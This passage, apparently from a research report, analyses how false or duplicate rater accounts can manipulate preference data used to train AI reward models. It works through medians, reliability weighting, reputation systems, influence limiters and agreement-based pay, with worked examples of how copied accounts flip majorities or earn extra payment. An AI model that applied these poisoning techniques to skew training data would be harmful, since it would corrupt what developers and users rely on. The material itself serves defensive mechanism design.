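The researchers prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. They avoid this limit by allowing a small incentive to lie and assuming that the developer can adjust the model's features independently. The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater. If all raters are honest, the loss compared with the best model also shrinks as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

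This guarantee applies to a fixed set of raters who may lie but may not enter twice. In the 100-account example, 60 accounts favour A and 40 favour B, so the median rater favours A. Adding 20 false accounts that favour B creates a tie, and adding 21 gives B the majority. If every account must submit 50 comparisons, as the algorithm's equal-sized datasets suggest, the 20 accounts needed for a tie must submit 1,000 comparisons in total. If the operator accepts accounts with fewer comparisons, the attack takes less work, but the estimates also become less certain and the guarantee weaker.

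False accounts can weaken the guarantee even when they do not move the median. Part of the researchers' limit on the loss is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of accounts and n is the number of comparisons each one supplies. Doubling the number of accounts doubles that part if n stays the same, and each account would have to supply four times as many comparisons to keep it from growing.

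How well a median resists extra accounts depends on how much honest raters differ. Suppose the weights that 101 honest raters prefer for a feature are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Their median and mean are both 0. Ten false accounts at 1 raise the median to 0.10 and the mean to 0.09, so the median here resists them no better than a mean of scores with a fixed range. If most honest raters were close to 0, the median would hardly move.

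When opinion is divided, the median can change abruptly. With 60 raters at 1 and 40 at −1, it stays at 1 until 20 false accounts at −1 create a tie, and one more moves it to −1. The mean starts at 0.2 and falls a little with every false account, which gives an operator more warning. Tournesol, a public platform that collects comparisons, uses a modified median that limits how far each account can pull the result. The target rules described earlier would remove all gain from extra accounts, but a single dissenting account can keep the result at the default.

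*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an experiment in which such a defence failed. Hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to it, and an attacker adds false hospitals. The defence used the median size of the updates as its reference, but with 15 false hospitals, the median update was itself false. The model's AUC, a measure of accuracy, averaged 0.44, which is below the 0.5 that guessing scores. Model updates are a different kind of data from comparisons, but with either kind, a median protects against outliers only while the false accounts are a minority.

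### What developers disclose

Researchers who publish datasets often explain how they recruited raters and combined their answers, but they say less about how much influence one person can have. Kilcher and colleagues merged rankings from several volunteers with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds a ranking from majority preferences between pairs. Each ranking of the same replies counts once, so someone who ranks them from two accounts is counted twice. The team used moderation and spam filters, but acknowledged that some people may have entered data automatically. They left the effect of uneven contributions to further research.

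*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has one of the clearest limits on how many conversations each person can contribute. The project asked participants to hold six conversations with language models, two of each of three types, but some did not follow the instructions. The researchers therefore marked a balanced subset in which everyone has either three or six conversations, divided equally among the types. It contains 6,669 conversations (84% of the total) from 1,246 people. However, a person with two accounts could have had twelve conversations in it.

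The same project used recruitment quotas to make part of its sample representative. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that builds on the dataset, reports that the project recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the research platform Prolific, including samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Quotas prevent a false account from gaining extra weight by claiming to belong to a small group, but the account can still take a real member's place. Whether it does depends on Prolific's identity checks.

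In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that it regularly sent high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers. About half came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. With so few people, and daily contact over a messaging service, a hidden second account would be harder to maintain than on a public site, but it could noticeably change the data.

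Google's *LaMDA* paper (2022) suggests statistical estimation as one possible way to make its crowdworkers more representative in future. It also reports that several volunteers took part in more than one conversation-collection session. According to the paper, its demographic figures count these volunteers more than once because the team had removed identifying information to protect privacy. Outside readers therefore cannot tell exactly how many people the figures represent.

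Less information is available about feedback from ordinary users. Han and colleagues applied no major filtering to their dataset of "Love" reactions and kept adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the harm. In describing this process, they mention no limit on how many reactions one user could contribute. In its explanation of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI also does not specify how much one account's ratings could count.

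Weighting raters differently can change the data a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, a simple way of weighting raters by reliability. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

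## Weights earned by a track record

An operator can also weight accounts by how well they have judged in the past. Many pipelines do this by giving more weight to accounts that usually agree with the others. A new account has no record, so weighting by track record may remove the advantage of extra accounts, depending on what the operator measures the record against.

### Reliability inferred from agreement

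The statisticians Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in 1979 to estimate clinicians' error rates without knowing the right answers. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. It alternates between estimating the true answers, using the raters' estimated error rates, and updating those error rates to fit the new answers. The original method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, but a simpler version with one accuracy per rater works the same way.

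Suppose three raters compare the same five pairs of responses.

| Rater | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | A | A | A | A | 0.80 |
| Q | A | A | A | A | B | 0.73 |
| R | A | B | B | A | A | 0.67 |
| Share choosing A | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | |

One round has three steps.

1. Treat the share of raters who chose a response as the probability that it is the better one.
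2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the average probability of the responses they chose. For P this is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3)/5 = 0.80.
3. Estimate the answers again, with more weight for accurate raters. A rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the chosen response by p/(1 − p), which is 4 for P, 2.75 for Q and 2 for R. On pair 2, the odds in favour of A are 4 × 2.75/2 = 5.5, so A's probability rises from 67% to 85%.

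The pipeline then returns to step 2 with the new probabilities and continues until the estimates settle.

Now suppose R opens two more accounts and submits the same five answers through each. A short formula gives the effect on step 2. If there were n accounts and someone adds m copies of one rater, an existing account's estimated accuracy changes from r to

(nr + mg)/(n + m),

where g is the share of items on which that account agrees with the copied rater. R always agrees with R, so g is 1 and R's estimate rises. An honest account's estimate falls whenever it agrees with the copies less often than its current estimate. P agrees with R on three pairs out of five, so P falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

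| Rater | One account each | R has three accounts | R has three accounts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Q | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

R's estimate, which was the lowest, is now the highest. On pair 2, a plain majority vote would favour B by three accounts to two, but this method gives B a probability of 94% after one round. In the second round, Q's estimate drops below one half, so the method begins to count Q's choice of a response as evidence against that response. With only one extra account, B would still have been the favourite on pair 2, with a probability of 62%, whereas a majority vote would have been tied.

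Copying can also succeed against a much larger honest group. Suppose 100 honest raters each pick the better response 80% of the time, and an attacker adds 50 accounts that all submit the same random answers. After one round, the method estimates the copies' accuracy at 67% and the honest raters' at 62%. On pairs where the copies chose the worse response, they now win nearly nine times in ten, compared with about one time in ten under a majority vote. With more rounds, the copies' estimated accuracy approaches 100% and the honest raters' approaches 50%. The method fails because it treats the 50 identical answers as independent observations.

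An operator can include some questions with known answers, often called a gold set. This would catch the random answers above, but not an attacker who answers the easy questions properly and lies only about the responses that matter. Comparisons of taste also rarely have known answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) makes a similar point about open-ended tasks such as translation, where several answers may be equally good.

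When there is no true answer, the method uses the consensus instead. Suppose 60 raters prefer the shorter response in every pair and 40 prefer the longer. Step 2 gives the larger group an accuracy of 0.6 and the smaller group 0.4. In step 3, the votes of the 40 count against the longer responses, so all 100 accounts support the shorter ones. The estimated probability that shorter is better rises to nearly 1, and the 40 honest raters are scored as wrong every time. The Bradley–Terry model would have recorded a 60-to-40 split.

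### Why trust needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that the problem goes beyond one statistical method. They studied reputation functions, which score each account using a record of how accounts have dealt with one another. A reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of dealings, not on which account is which. Traupman summarises their result as showing that every system with symmetric reputations is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

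An attacker can exploit a symmetric scoring function by copying every account. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, and the attacker opens 1,000 more, one to imitate each of them. Whenever one real account praises another, the attacker makes the corresponding false accounts do the same. The record now has two identical halves, and a symmetric function must give matching accounts the same score, so the attacker owns an account that scores as highly as the most trusted real one. A symmetric function can prevent the attacker from gaining this way only by giving every account the same score, which makes the scores useless.

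The argument fails if the operator starts from an account it already trusts, because the attacker can copy that account's behaviour but cannot make the operator start from the copy. Traupman mentions a scheme based on maximum flow. Accounts that trust one another are joined by links of limited capacity, perhaps created by vouching, and an account's reputation is the largest flow that can reach it from the trusted account. An attacker can add any number of false accounts and links between them, but all flow to them must pass through the links that honest accounts gave the attacker. If those links carry three units in total, no false account can have a reputation above three. The operator must also make the false accounts share those three units when it counts votes, since 100 accounts with three units each would otherwise have a combined weight of 300.

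A starting point is necessary but does not solve every problem. Cheng and Friedman proved that certain asymmetric functions are safe. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. Their paper, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, proposes stricter requirements to resist what they call strongly beneficial Sybil attacks. In *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, Tang (2008) compared several families of reputation systems, including maximum flow and Google's PageRank, and found that systems that are harder to manipulate tend to use less of the available trust information.

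For comparison data, the starting point might be a few raters the developer knows or a set of the developer's own judgements. Other accounts then have to match the taste of those raters or the developer. A person with unusual preferences and few links to the starting point gets little weight, just as a false account does.

### The influence limiter

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, gives accounts influence only after they have improved the system's predictions. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like a film or an article. Their paper *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* explains it for a single target user, whose later rating shows whether each prediction was right.

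The operator first chooses n, the number of false accounts to withstand, and c, the most total damage it will accept from them. Damage is the increase in prediction error summed over all items, where the error on each item ranges from 0 to 1. The limiter then keeps a balance for every account.

1. A new account starts with a balance of c/n. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, this is 0.001.
2. When the account rates an item, the limiter works out where the prediction would go if the rating had full weight. It moves the prediction only a fraction of the way there, equal to the account's balance, or all the way if the balance is at least 1.
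3. When the target user rates the item, the limiter calculates how much the error would have changed at full weight.
4. It multiplies that change by the same fraction. If the error went down, it adds the result to the account's balance, and if the error went up, it subtracts it.

Since the error on an item can rise by at most 1, an account can never lose more than its balance. The harm it does is therefore at most the good it has already done plus c/n, and 1,000 false accounts can together do net damage of at most 1, the same as making one prediction completely wrong. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee involves no payments and holds however few raters are honest. Raters who want as much influence as possible should also rate honestly, because they earn influence through accurate ratings.

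Copies gain much less here than under the Dawid–Skene method. If an account with full influence has already moved a prediction to the right value, a second account with the same information cannot improve it and earns nothing. Agreement with other accounts earns no credit unless the target user also agrees.

Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule also limits the effect of each extra vote, but its limit never changes, whereas the influence limiter lifts the limit for good raters. Suppose each rating from an honest newcomer would cut the error by 0.2 at full weight. The newcomer's balance then grows by 20% per item and takes 38 items to get from 0.001 to 1. If the operator prepares for a million false accounts instead of 1,000, the starting balance is 1,000 times smaller, but the newcomer needs only twice as many items, 76.

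### What the limiter discards

During those 38 items, the system makes little use of a good rater. At full weight, the ratings would have reduced the total error by 7.6, but they reduce it by only about 1, so the operator loses about 6.6. In general, Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any (n, c)-robust system must lose an amount proportional to log(n/c) in the worst case.

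When many accounts guess at random, a few will look skilled by luck. If 1,000 accounts each guess between two equally likely answers, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. Among a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times in a row. The operator has to wait long enough to tell a good rater from the luckiest guesser, and the wait grows with the number of guessers. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, the wait never ends and the operator must discard everything that honest raters contribute. Conitzer's theorem on voting with free accounts is nearly as negative, although it concerns voters' incentives rather than statistical evidence.

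The bound on damage has two gaps that matter for training data. First, it limits only net damage over all items, so an attacker can do honest work on hundreds of ordinary prompts and then use the accumulated influence on a few prompts about one company. The company still gets what it wanted, even though the total error may be lower than if the attacker had never joined. Second, the limiter measures only the immediate change in a prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker who knows the prediction algorithm could submit ratings that do little immediate harm but distort later predictions.

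The limiter handles differences in taste well when it serves one person. It scores raters against what that person later says, so two people with opposite tastes can give influence to different raters. A reward model usually serves everyone, so the developer might ask a trusted panel to judge some of the comparisons and give more influence to accounts that help predict the panel's choices.

Accounts would then earn influence very slowly when comparisons are close. Suppose the system starts each prediction at 50% and measures squared error, and an honest account would always move the prediction to the right probability. The account typically needs about 44 comparisons to get from a balance of 0.001 to 1 if 95% of the panel prefers A, but about 1,350 if only 60% does. At full weight, its forecast of 60% reduces the error by 0.09 when the panel member picks A but increases it by 0.11 when the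 member picks B, an average improvement of only 0.01. A typical visitor to Arena casts only a few votes, so hardly anyone there would earn noticeable influence on questions that closely divide people.

### Replacing a damaged account

A bad record deters people only if they have to keep it. According to Tang, one of the standard ways to cheat is to abandon an account once its reputation drops too low. If new accounts start with an average reliability of 0.7, anyone whose estimate has fallen to 0.5 can get back to 0.7 by registering again. The operator can remove this incentive only by treating new accounts no better than the worst existing ones.

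Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable. In their model, random pairs of players meet each period, and each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of each name, but anyone can take a new name for free. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players occasionally make mistakes.

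When players have permanent names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, and almost everyone cooperates. But if players can change names freely, one can defect and return as a newcomer. Everyone could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, but then one mistake would end all cooperation.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, a newcomer who meets an established player in good standing cooperates, while the established player usually defects. Anyone who takes a new name goes through this treatment again, so established players keep their names and behave well. If a share α of the players leaves each period, the average payoff per period is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. That is 0.95 if a tenth of the players leaves and 0.86 if a quarter does. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population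 with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better. Honest newcomers bear the loss because nobody can distinguish them from offenders with new names.

In this model, dues are most efficient when established players receive what newcomers give up. Schemes that start newcomers on low stakes until they build a reputation waste more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. The influence limiter resembles such a scheme, since it ignores most of a new rater's information and nobody benefits. A labelling company could instead pay less for a worker's first few hundred comparisons and more for later ones. This would discourage workers motivated by money from replacing their accounts, but it would not deter campaigners.

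An entry fee is another kind of dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy people from defecting can keep poor people out. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A player can gain 1 by defecting once, so the fee has to be about 100 to deter the wealthy. If players stay for ten periods on average, a poor player can expect to gain at most about 10 from taking part and would rather stay away. Friedman and Resnick prefer an early version of proof of personhood, in which a trusted intermediary issues each person only one identifier without learning which pseudonym the person uses.

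The influence limiter largely passes this test, because a new account has almost no influence. Someone who replaces an exhausted account gains only another c/n. But n has to cover every account the attacker ever opens, including abandoned ones. If the operator sets n to 1,000 and an attacker opens ten accounts a day, the guarantee stops holding after 100 days.

### When most accounts are hostile

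A few ratings from the operator can sometimes make a dataset usable even when honest accounts are a minority. Steinhardt and colleagues consider raters who judge the quality of a large set of items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may lie, collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The operator wants to find the best items, such as the top 10%, and rates a small random sample itself.

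Without its own ratings, the operator could not succeed when α is below one half. The attacker could invent a group that behaves exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, so that it praises a poor response as consistently as the reliable raters praise a good one. The operator could not tell from the raters' data alone which group to believe. Its own sample of ratings lets it tell them apart, serving the same purpose as the trusted starting point in a reputation system.

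The method has four steps.

1. The operator assigns each rater a random selection of items and collects the ratings.
2. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would put at the top, including items that the rater never saw. Two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so it cannot simply compare them in pairs. Instead, it looks for lists that fit the ratings while requiring the lists as a whole to follow only a few distinct patterns. Each list has a fixed length, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by praising half of all the items.
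3. The operator rates its own sample after everyone else has finished, so that attackers cannot adapt to it.
4. The operator keeps the fraction α of lists that fit its sample best, averages them and uses the average to choose the final set.

This works because the reliable raters' lists are nearly the same. If α is 0.2, there can be at most five separate groups as large as theirs, and the operator needs only enough ratings to tell which group is right.

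Steinhardt and colleagues prove that neither the operator's work nor each rater's has to grow with the size of the dataset, as long as there are as many raters as items. But the number of ratings per rater grows in proportion to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where β is the fraction of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 12.5 million, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. The corresponding figure for the operator is about 6,200. The researchers think the requirement for raters is probably far from the best possible, and the formula they hope for would give about 1,600. The result shows that recovery is possible in principle, but without a better bound it gives no practical guarantee for a platform whose visitors each cast a handful of votes.

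False accounts also make the task harder by lowering α. With 1,000 reliable raters and 4,000 false accounts, α is 0.2. Another 5,000 false accounts reduce it to 0.1 and multiply the bound on each rater's work by eight. The theorem also assumes random assignment, so it does not cover a site where people write their own prompts and choose what to judge.

### Whose taste counts as truth

Steinhardt and colleagues' method treats the operator's opinion as the truth. A reliable rater may be harsher or more lenient than the operator, but when the operator thinks one item is much better than another, the rater must on average think so too. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like playful answers, half like formal ones, and everyone is honest. If the operator likes formal answers, the method will select formal answers and treat the users who like playful ones as it would treat attackers.

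Weighting raters by their track record suits a developer that has written guidelines and needs thousands of people to apply them. The developer can judge a sample itself and use those judgments to find the accounts that follow the guidelines. A developer that wants to learn what the public prefers would have to assume the answer to decide which raters to trust. A randomly chosen panel of verified people would be a better standard, but each member's choice is only one opinion, and the developer has to preserve the panel's disagreements instead of reducing them to one correct answer.

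Another approach lets different groups of users apply different standards. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Each user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the number of dealings per user. The protocol does not have to determine which group is right, because people with different tastes can deal with different partners.

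A developer could imitate this by training a separate reward model for each group of like-minded accounts and letting users choose among the resulting chatbots. An attacker's accounts could then form their own group, but they would affect only the people who chose that group's chatbot. If the developer has to release one chatbot for everyone, it still has to decide how much weight to give each group, and an attacker can easily inflate a group's size with fake accounts.

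## Paying raters for agreement when one worker holds several accounts

A weighting rule can limit an account's influence on a model, but a worker who rates for a living cares about pay. A flat rate per comparison pays the same for careful work and random clicking, and the platform usually has no answer key to tell them apart. Peer prediction needs no answer key because it pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, but those other raters must be other people.

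In the simplest version, output agreement, two raters judge the same item (a prompt with two responses), and both are paid if they choose the same response. In the ESP game, for example, two strangers scored points by typing the same label for an image. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, point out that players could agree to type "a" or "the" for every image. Raters can likewise always choose the response on the left. They then agree every time without reading anything, while honest raters sometimes disagree and earn less.

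### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removed this incentive by using more than one item per rater. The simplest form of its rule has two steps.

1. Two raters judge the same item, and each earns one point if they agree.
2. The platform picks another item that only the first rater judged and a third that only the second judged. If the answers to these unrelated items match, each rater loses one point.

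Raters who always choose the left response match in both steps and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins match half the time in each step, so they also average 0.

Suppose that each answer is correct for half of the items and that two honest raters each find the better response with probability 0.8. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their answers to unrelated items match half the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points on average. For accuracy p, this average is (2p − 1)²/2. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when everyone else works hard and reports truthfully, doing the same is each rater's best choice, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The platform only has to pay enough per point to cover the raters' effort. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the original peer prediction method also required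 the operator to know in advance how raters' judgements are correlated.

The two-step rule can fail when raters choose from more than two answers. If one rater finds response A slightly better, a partner may well find it much better, and they would match more often if both always reported "much better". Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. The rule depends on a condition that held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

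Their alternative, called Correlated Agreement, uses a table with one entry for each pair of answers i and j:

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j).

The table's entry for answers i and j is positive if two raters give those answers to the same item more often than they would by chance. The rule counts every such pair as a match, so "slightly better" can match "much better". Truthful raters earn the sum of the positive entries, and no other way of reporting their judgements can earn more. Raters who ignore the item earn 0, because each row of the table adds up to zero.

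### A private answer list

Both rules assume that raters' reports are independent given the item, so two raters agree more often than chance only because they looked at the same item. Dasgupta and Ghosh add in a footnote that the platform hides raters' identities from one another to prevent collusion, but this does not help when one person holds both accounts.

Suppose a worker prepares a list with a random answer for every item, and two accounts follow it. They match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 with no work. An account that follows the list but has an honest partner matches on half of both the shared and the unrelated items, so it earns 0. If q is the chance that an account's partner belongs to the same worker, an account following the list earns 0.5q on average. This is more than the honest rater's 0.18 when q is above 0.36.

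The list pays more per account than honest work whenever q exceeds (2p − 1)². If the platform draws partners at random and the worker holds k of N accounts, q = (k − 1)/(N − 1).

| Accuracy p | Honest pay | q must exceed | Accounts needed out of 10 | Out of 100 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 7 | 65 | 641 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 5 | 37 | 361 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 3 | 17 | 161 |
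| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 5 | 41 |

The last row is the most worrying for comparison data. If raters split 60 to 40 over which response is better, honest raters agree barely more often than chance, and five accounts out of 100 are enough to make the list pay better than honest rating. An honest rater who sides with the 40% on every item does worse still, because they match a randomly chosen partner only 40% of the time and earn 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 on average.

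Counting effort lowers the threshold further. If judging an item with 80% accuracy takes effort the worker values at 0.10, honest work nets 0.08 per item, and following the list pays more once q exceeds 0.16, which takes 17 accounts out of 100. These figures also assume that the worker would otherwise do honest work through every account. A worker who would otherwise have one account earns 0.18 per item honestly, before subtracting effort. Seven accounts out of 100 that follow a list earn a combined 7 × 0.5 × 6/99 = 0.21 for each item they all answer, with no effort.

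Honest raters lose money too, because they earn 0 whenever their partner uses the list. If 37 of 100 accounts use it, an honest rater's average pay falls from 0.18 to 0.11. Honest raters may also lose work. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes Sybil workers who share random answers so that the platform rejects independent workers who disagree with them.

Researchers have tried to stop raters from coordinating by making it hard to tell items apart. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of workers who agree to give one answer to odd-numbered tasks and the other to even-numbered tasks, and proposes shuffling the numbers. Shnayder and colleagues similarly rely on a random order of items to rule out strategies that change from item to item. But raters can still identify a comparison by its text. Two accounts can always choose the response whose first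 word comes earlier in the alphabet, regardless of the item's number or which side the response is on.

Shnayder and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which graders judge an essay by its length instead of its quality. Their rule discourages this if honest judgements of quality produce a higher expected score than any shortcut of this kind. But if one person owns two accounts and answers on both from a private list, split evenly between the two possible answers, the accounts earn the highest score possible, which honest raters could match only by agreeing every time.

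### One judgement, several payments

The worker can also judge an item honestly and enter the same answer through every account that receives it. Each account still earns 0.18 when paired with an honest partner, but it earns 0.50 when paired with another of the worker's accounts, because copied answers always agree. The average is 0.18 + 0.32q, so copying pays more than independent honest work for any q above zero. Even if the platform never pairs two of the worker's accounts, k accounts earn k payments of 0.18 for one judgement.

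Suppose three accounts receive the same item and one worker owns two of them. If the platform picks each account's partner at random from the other two, each of the worker's accounts earns 0.34 on average. The worker therefore earns 0.68 for a single judgement, while the honest rater who owns the third account earns 0.18. Agreement payments, like VCG payments, are calculated as if each account belonged to a different person.

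The dataset now has three labels but only two opinions. If n labels on an item include k copies of one judgement, and the rest are independent, the average of all the labels is only as precise as the average of

n² / (k² + n − k)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For three labels with two copies, it is 9/5 = 1.8. For 100 labels with 20 copies, it is about 21. Keeping one copy and deleting the other 19 would leave 81 independent labels, so the copies do more harm than if the platform had simply lost them. They add no information, and they give one person's opinion 20 times the weight of anyone else's.

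The loss also affects majority votes. When three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, but this falls to 80% if two of the labels are copies, because the copied judgement always wins. The data still look better, because the average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 68% to 79%. A platform that estimated rater accuracy from agreement would get 88% instead of 80%.

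*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a contract that pays preference annotators a bonus if their average agreement over a set of items reaches a threshold. If the platform measured agreement against other accounts and set the threshold at 70%, an honest rater who agreed with other raters 68% of the time would usually miss it over a long series of items. The same rater would average 71% if one pairing in ten were with their own second account, giving identical answers.

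### Random pairing and limits on overlap

Random assignment works much better in a large workforce than in a small one. Suppose each item goes to three accounts. If a worker holds ten of 1,000 accounts, an item assigned to one of them will also go to another of them about 1.8% of the time. If the worker holds five of 20, this happens about 39% of the time. Random assignment therefore gives little protection to a specialist project with a few dozen experts, although the people running it may know the experts well enough not to need it.

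The platform also has to choose which items each worker sees. If workers can pick tasks from a list, or skip as many as they like, someone with several accounts can look for items that those accounts share. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts and aren't paid, so there are hardly any shared items to pair and no payments to adjust.

A platform can also limit how many items any two accounts have in common. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule already requires some separation, because it compares answers to items that only one of the two raters judged. *Sequential Peer Prediction* gives a way to assign tasks so that at least two workers judge each task and workers who share a task also have tasks they don't share.

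A limit on how many items any two accounts may share becomes weaker as a worker opens more accounts. Suppose every account judges 1,000 items and no two accounts may share more than ten. A worker with two accounts can then copy at most 1% of each account's work from the other. With 20 accounts, each can share ten items with each of the other 19, or 19% of its work in total. The limit therefore needs a large pool of accounts and random assignment, so that one worker's accounts rarely share as many items as it allows.

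### Items with known answers

A gold set can also catch accounts that do no work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 preference annotators. Each completed nine tasks, including two golden questions, and earned a bonus only by getting both golden questions right. Those who earned the bonus were more accurate on the other seven tasks than those who didn't.

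Two questions with known answers are too few to stop someone with many accounts from earning bonuses by guessing. If each question has two possible answers, a random guesser gets both right a quarter of the time and so earns three bonuses on average across 12 accounts. Requiring five correct answers out of five reduces the chance to about 3% per account, but a careful rater who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would still miss the bonus 23% of the time. Paying the bonus for, say, at least nine correct answers out of ten would better separate careful raters from guessers, but it would require more questions with known answers.

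Extra accounts can also reveal which questions are golden. In the workforce of 1,000, two given accounts share an ordinary item only about 0.2% of the time. If everyone receives the same golden questions, an item that appears in both accounts is almost certainly golden. The worker can answer it carefully and guess the rest. To prevent this, the platform needs a large supply of golden questions and has to give different ones to different accounts.

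Copied honest judgements are harder to detect because they are as accurate as the original. A worker who answers carefully and enters each answer through five accounts passes the golden questions on all five. Those questions measure accuracy, so they give no evidence that the answers are independent.

Researchers disagree about how much checking a platform needs. Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checks very wasteful at the scale required. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) cites a later result that rare checks against the truth are enough if the operator has a trusted evaluator. These views are compatible because rare checks work only when workers have a lot to lose. Suppose careful judgement costs a worker 10 cents of effort per answer and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the platform checks 1% of answers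 and fines workers for mistakes, care saves them an average of 0.3% of the fine per answer, so the fine must be above $33.33 to make care worthwhile. If the platform checks 10% of answers, a fine above $3.33 is enough.

### Deposits and delayed pay

A worker with a $33 fine and $5 of unpaid earnings will abandon the account and open another. A deposit gives the platform money it can keep when this happens. It also lets the platform use negative scores under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. To avoid negative payments, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment. An honest rater then averages 1.18 points per item and a random guesser averages 1. Honest work still earns more than guessing in any single account, but each extra account can now average one point per item by guessing at random, even if all its partners are honest.

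A refundable deposit costs an honest worker little. At 12% annual interest, tying up $50 for a month costs 50 cents. The deposit therefore does little to deter workers from opening accounts they expect to keep in good standing, including accounts that copy honest judgements. It also excludes workers who can't raise the money, which was Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees.

The platform can instead build the deposit from wages by delaying pay. For example, it might release earnings only after an account has completed 500 comparisons and passed its checks. Workers without savings can then join, but they have to wait for money they have earned, and a new account has almost no pay to forfeit at first.

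The closest formal analysis is *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013). An operator sends calculations to worker computers online, audits the results, rewards correct answers and fines cheats. Workers may form groups, including Sybil groups, whose members all return the same false result. The operator sets the rewards and fines so that the workers have only one equilibrium strategy. This works because the operator can redo a calculation to find the right answer, which a platform cannot do when it asks raters which of two poems is better.

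### Payments designed for an owner of many accounts

Jurca and Faltings address multiple accounts using the example of customer reviews for plumbers. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers, a bad one satisfies 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. A customer who gets good service concludes that the next customer has an 87% chance of getting it too. After bad service, that chance is 39%. The platform pays $1.54 for a positive review that matches another customer's and $2.62 for a negative one that matches. After good service, an honest review earns $1.34 on average and a false one earns $0.34. After bad service, an honest review earns $1.60 on average and a false one earns $0.60.

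Payments for agreement assume one review per person. Jurca and Faltings look for payments that earn a customer with several accounts the most in total when all their reviews are honest. They prove that such payments exist even if the customer controls every review but one. The rule in effect treats the controlled reviews as a single forecast of the remaining honest review and pays the customer for its accuracy. But in simulations of 5,000 random settings with up to 25 reviews, the cost grew exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reviews. No payment rule works if one person controls all of them.

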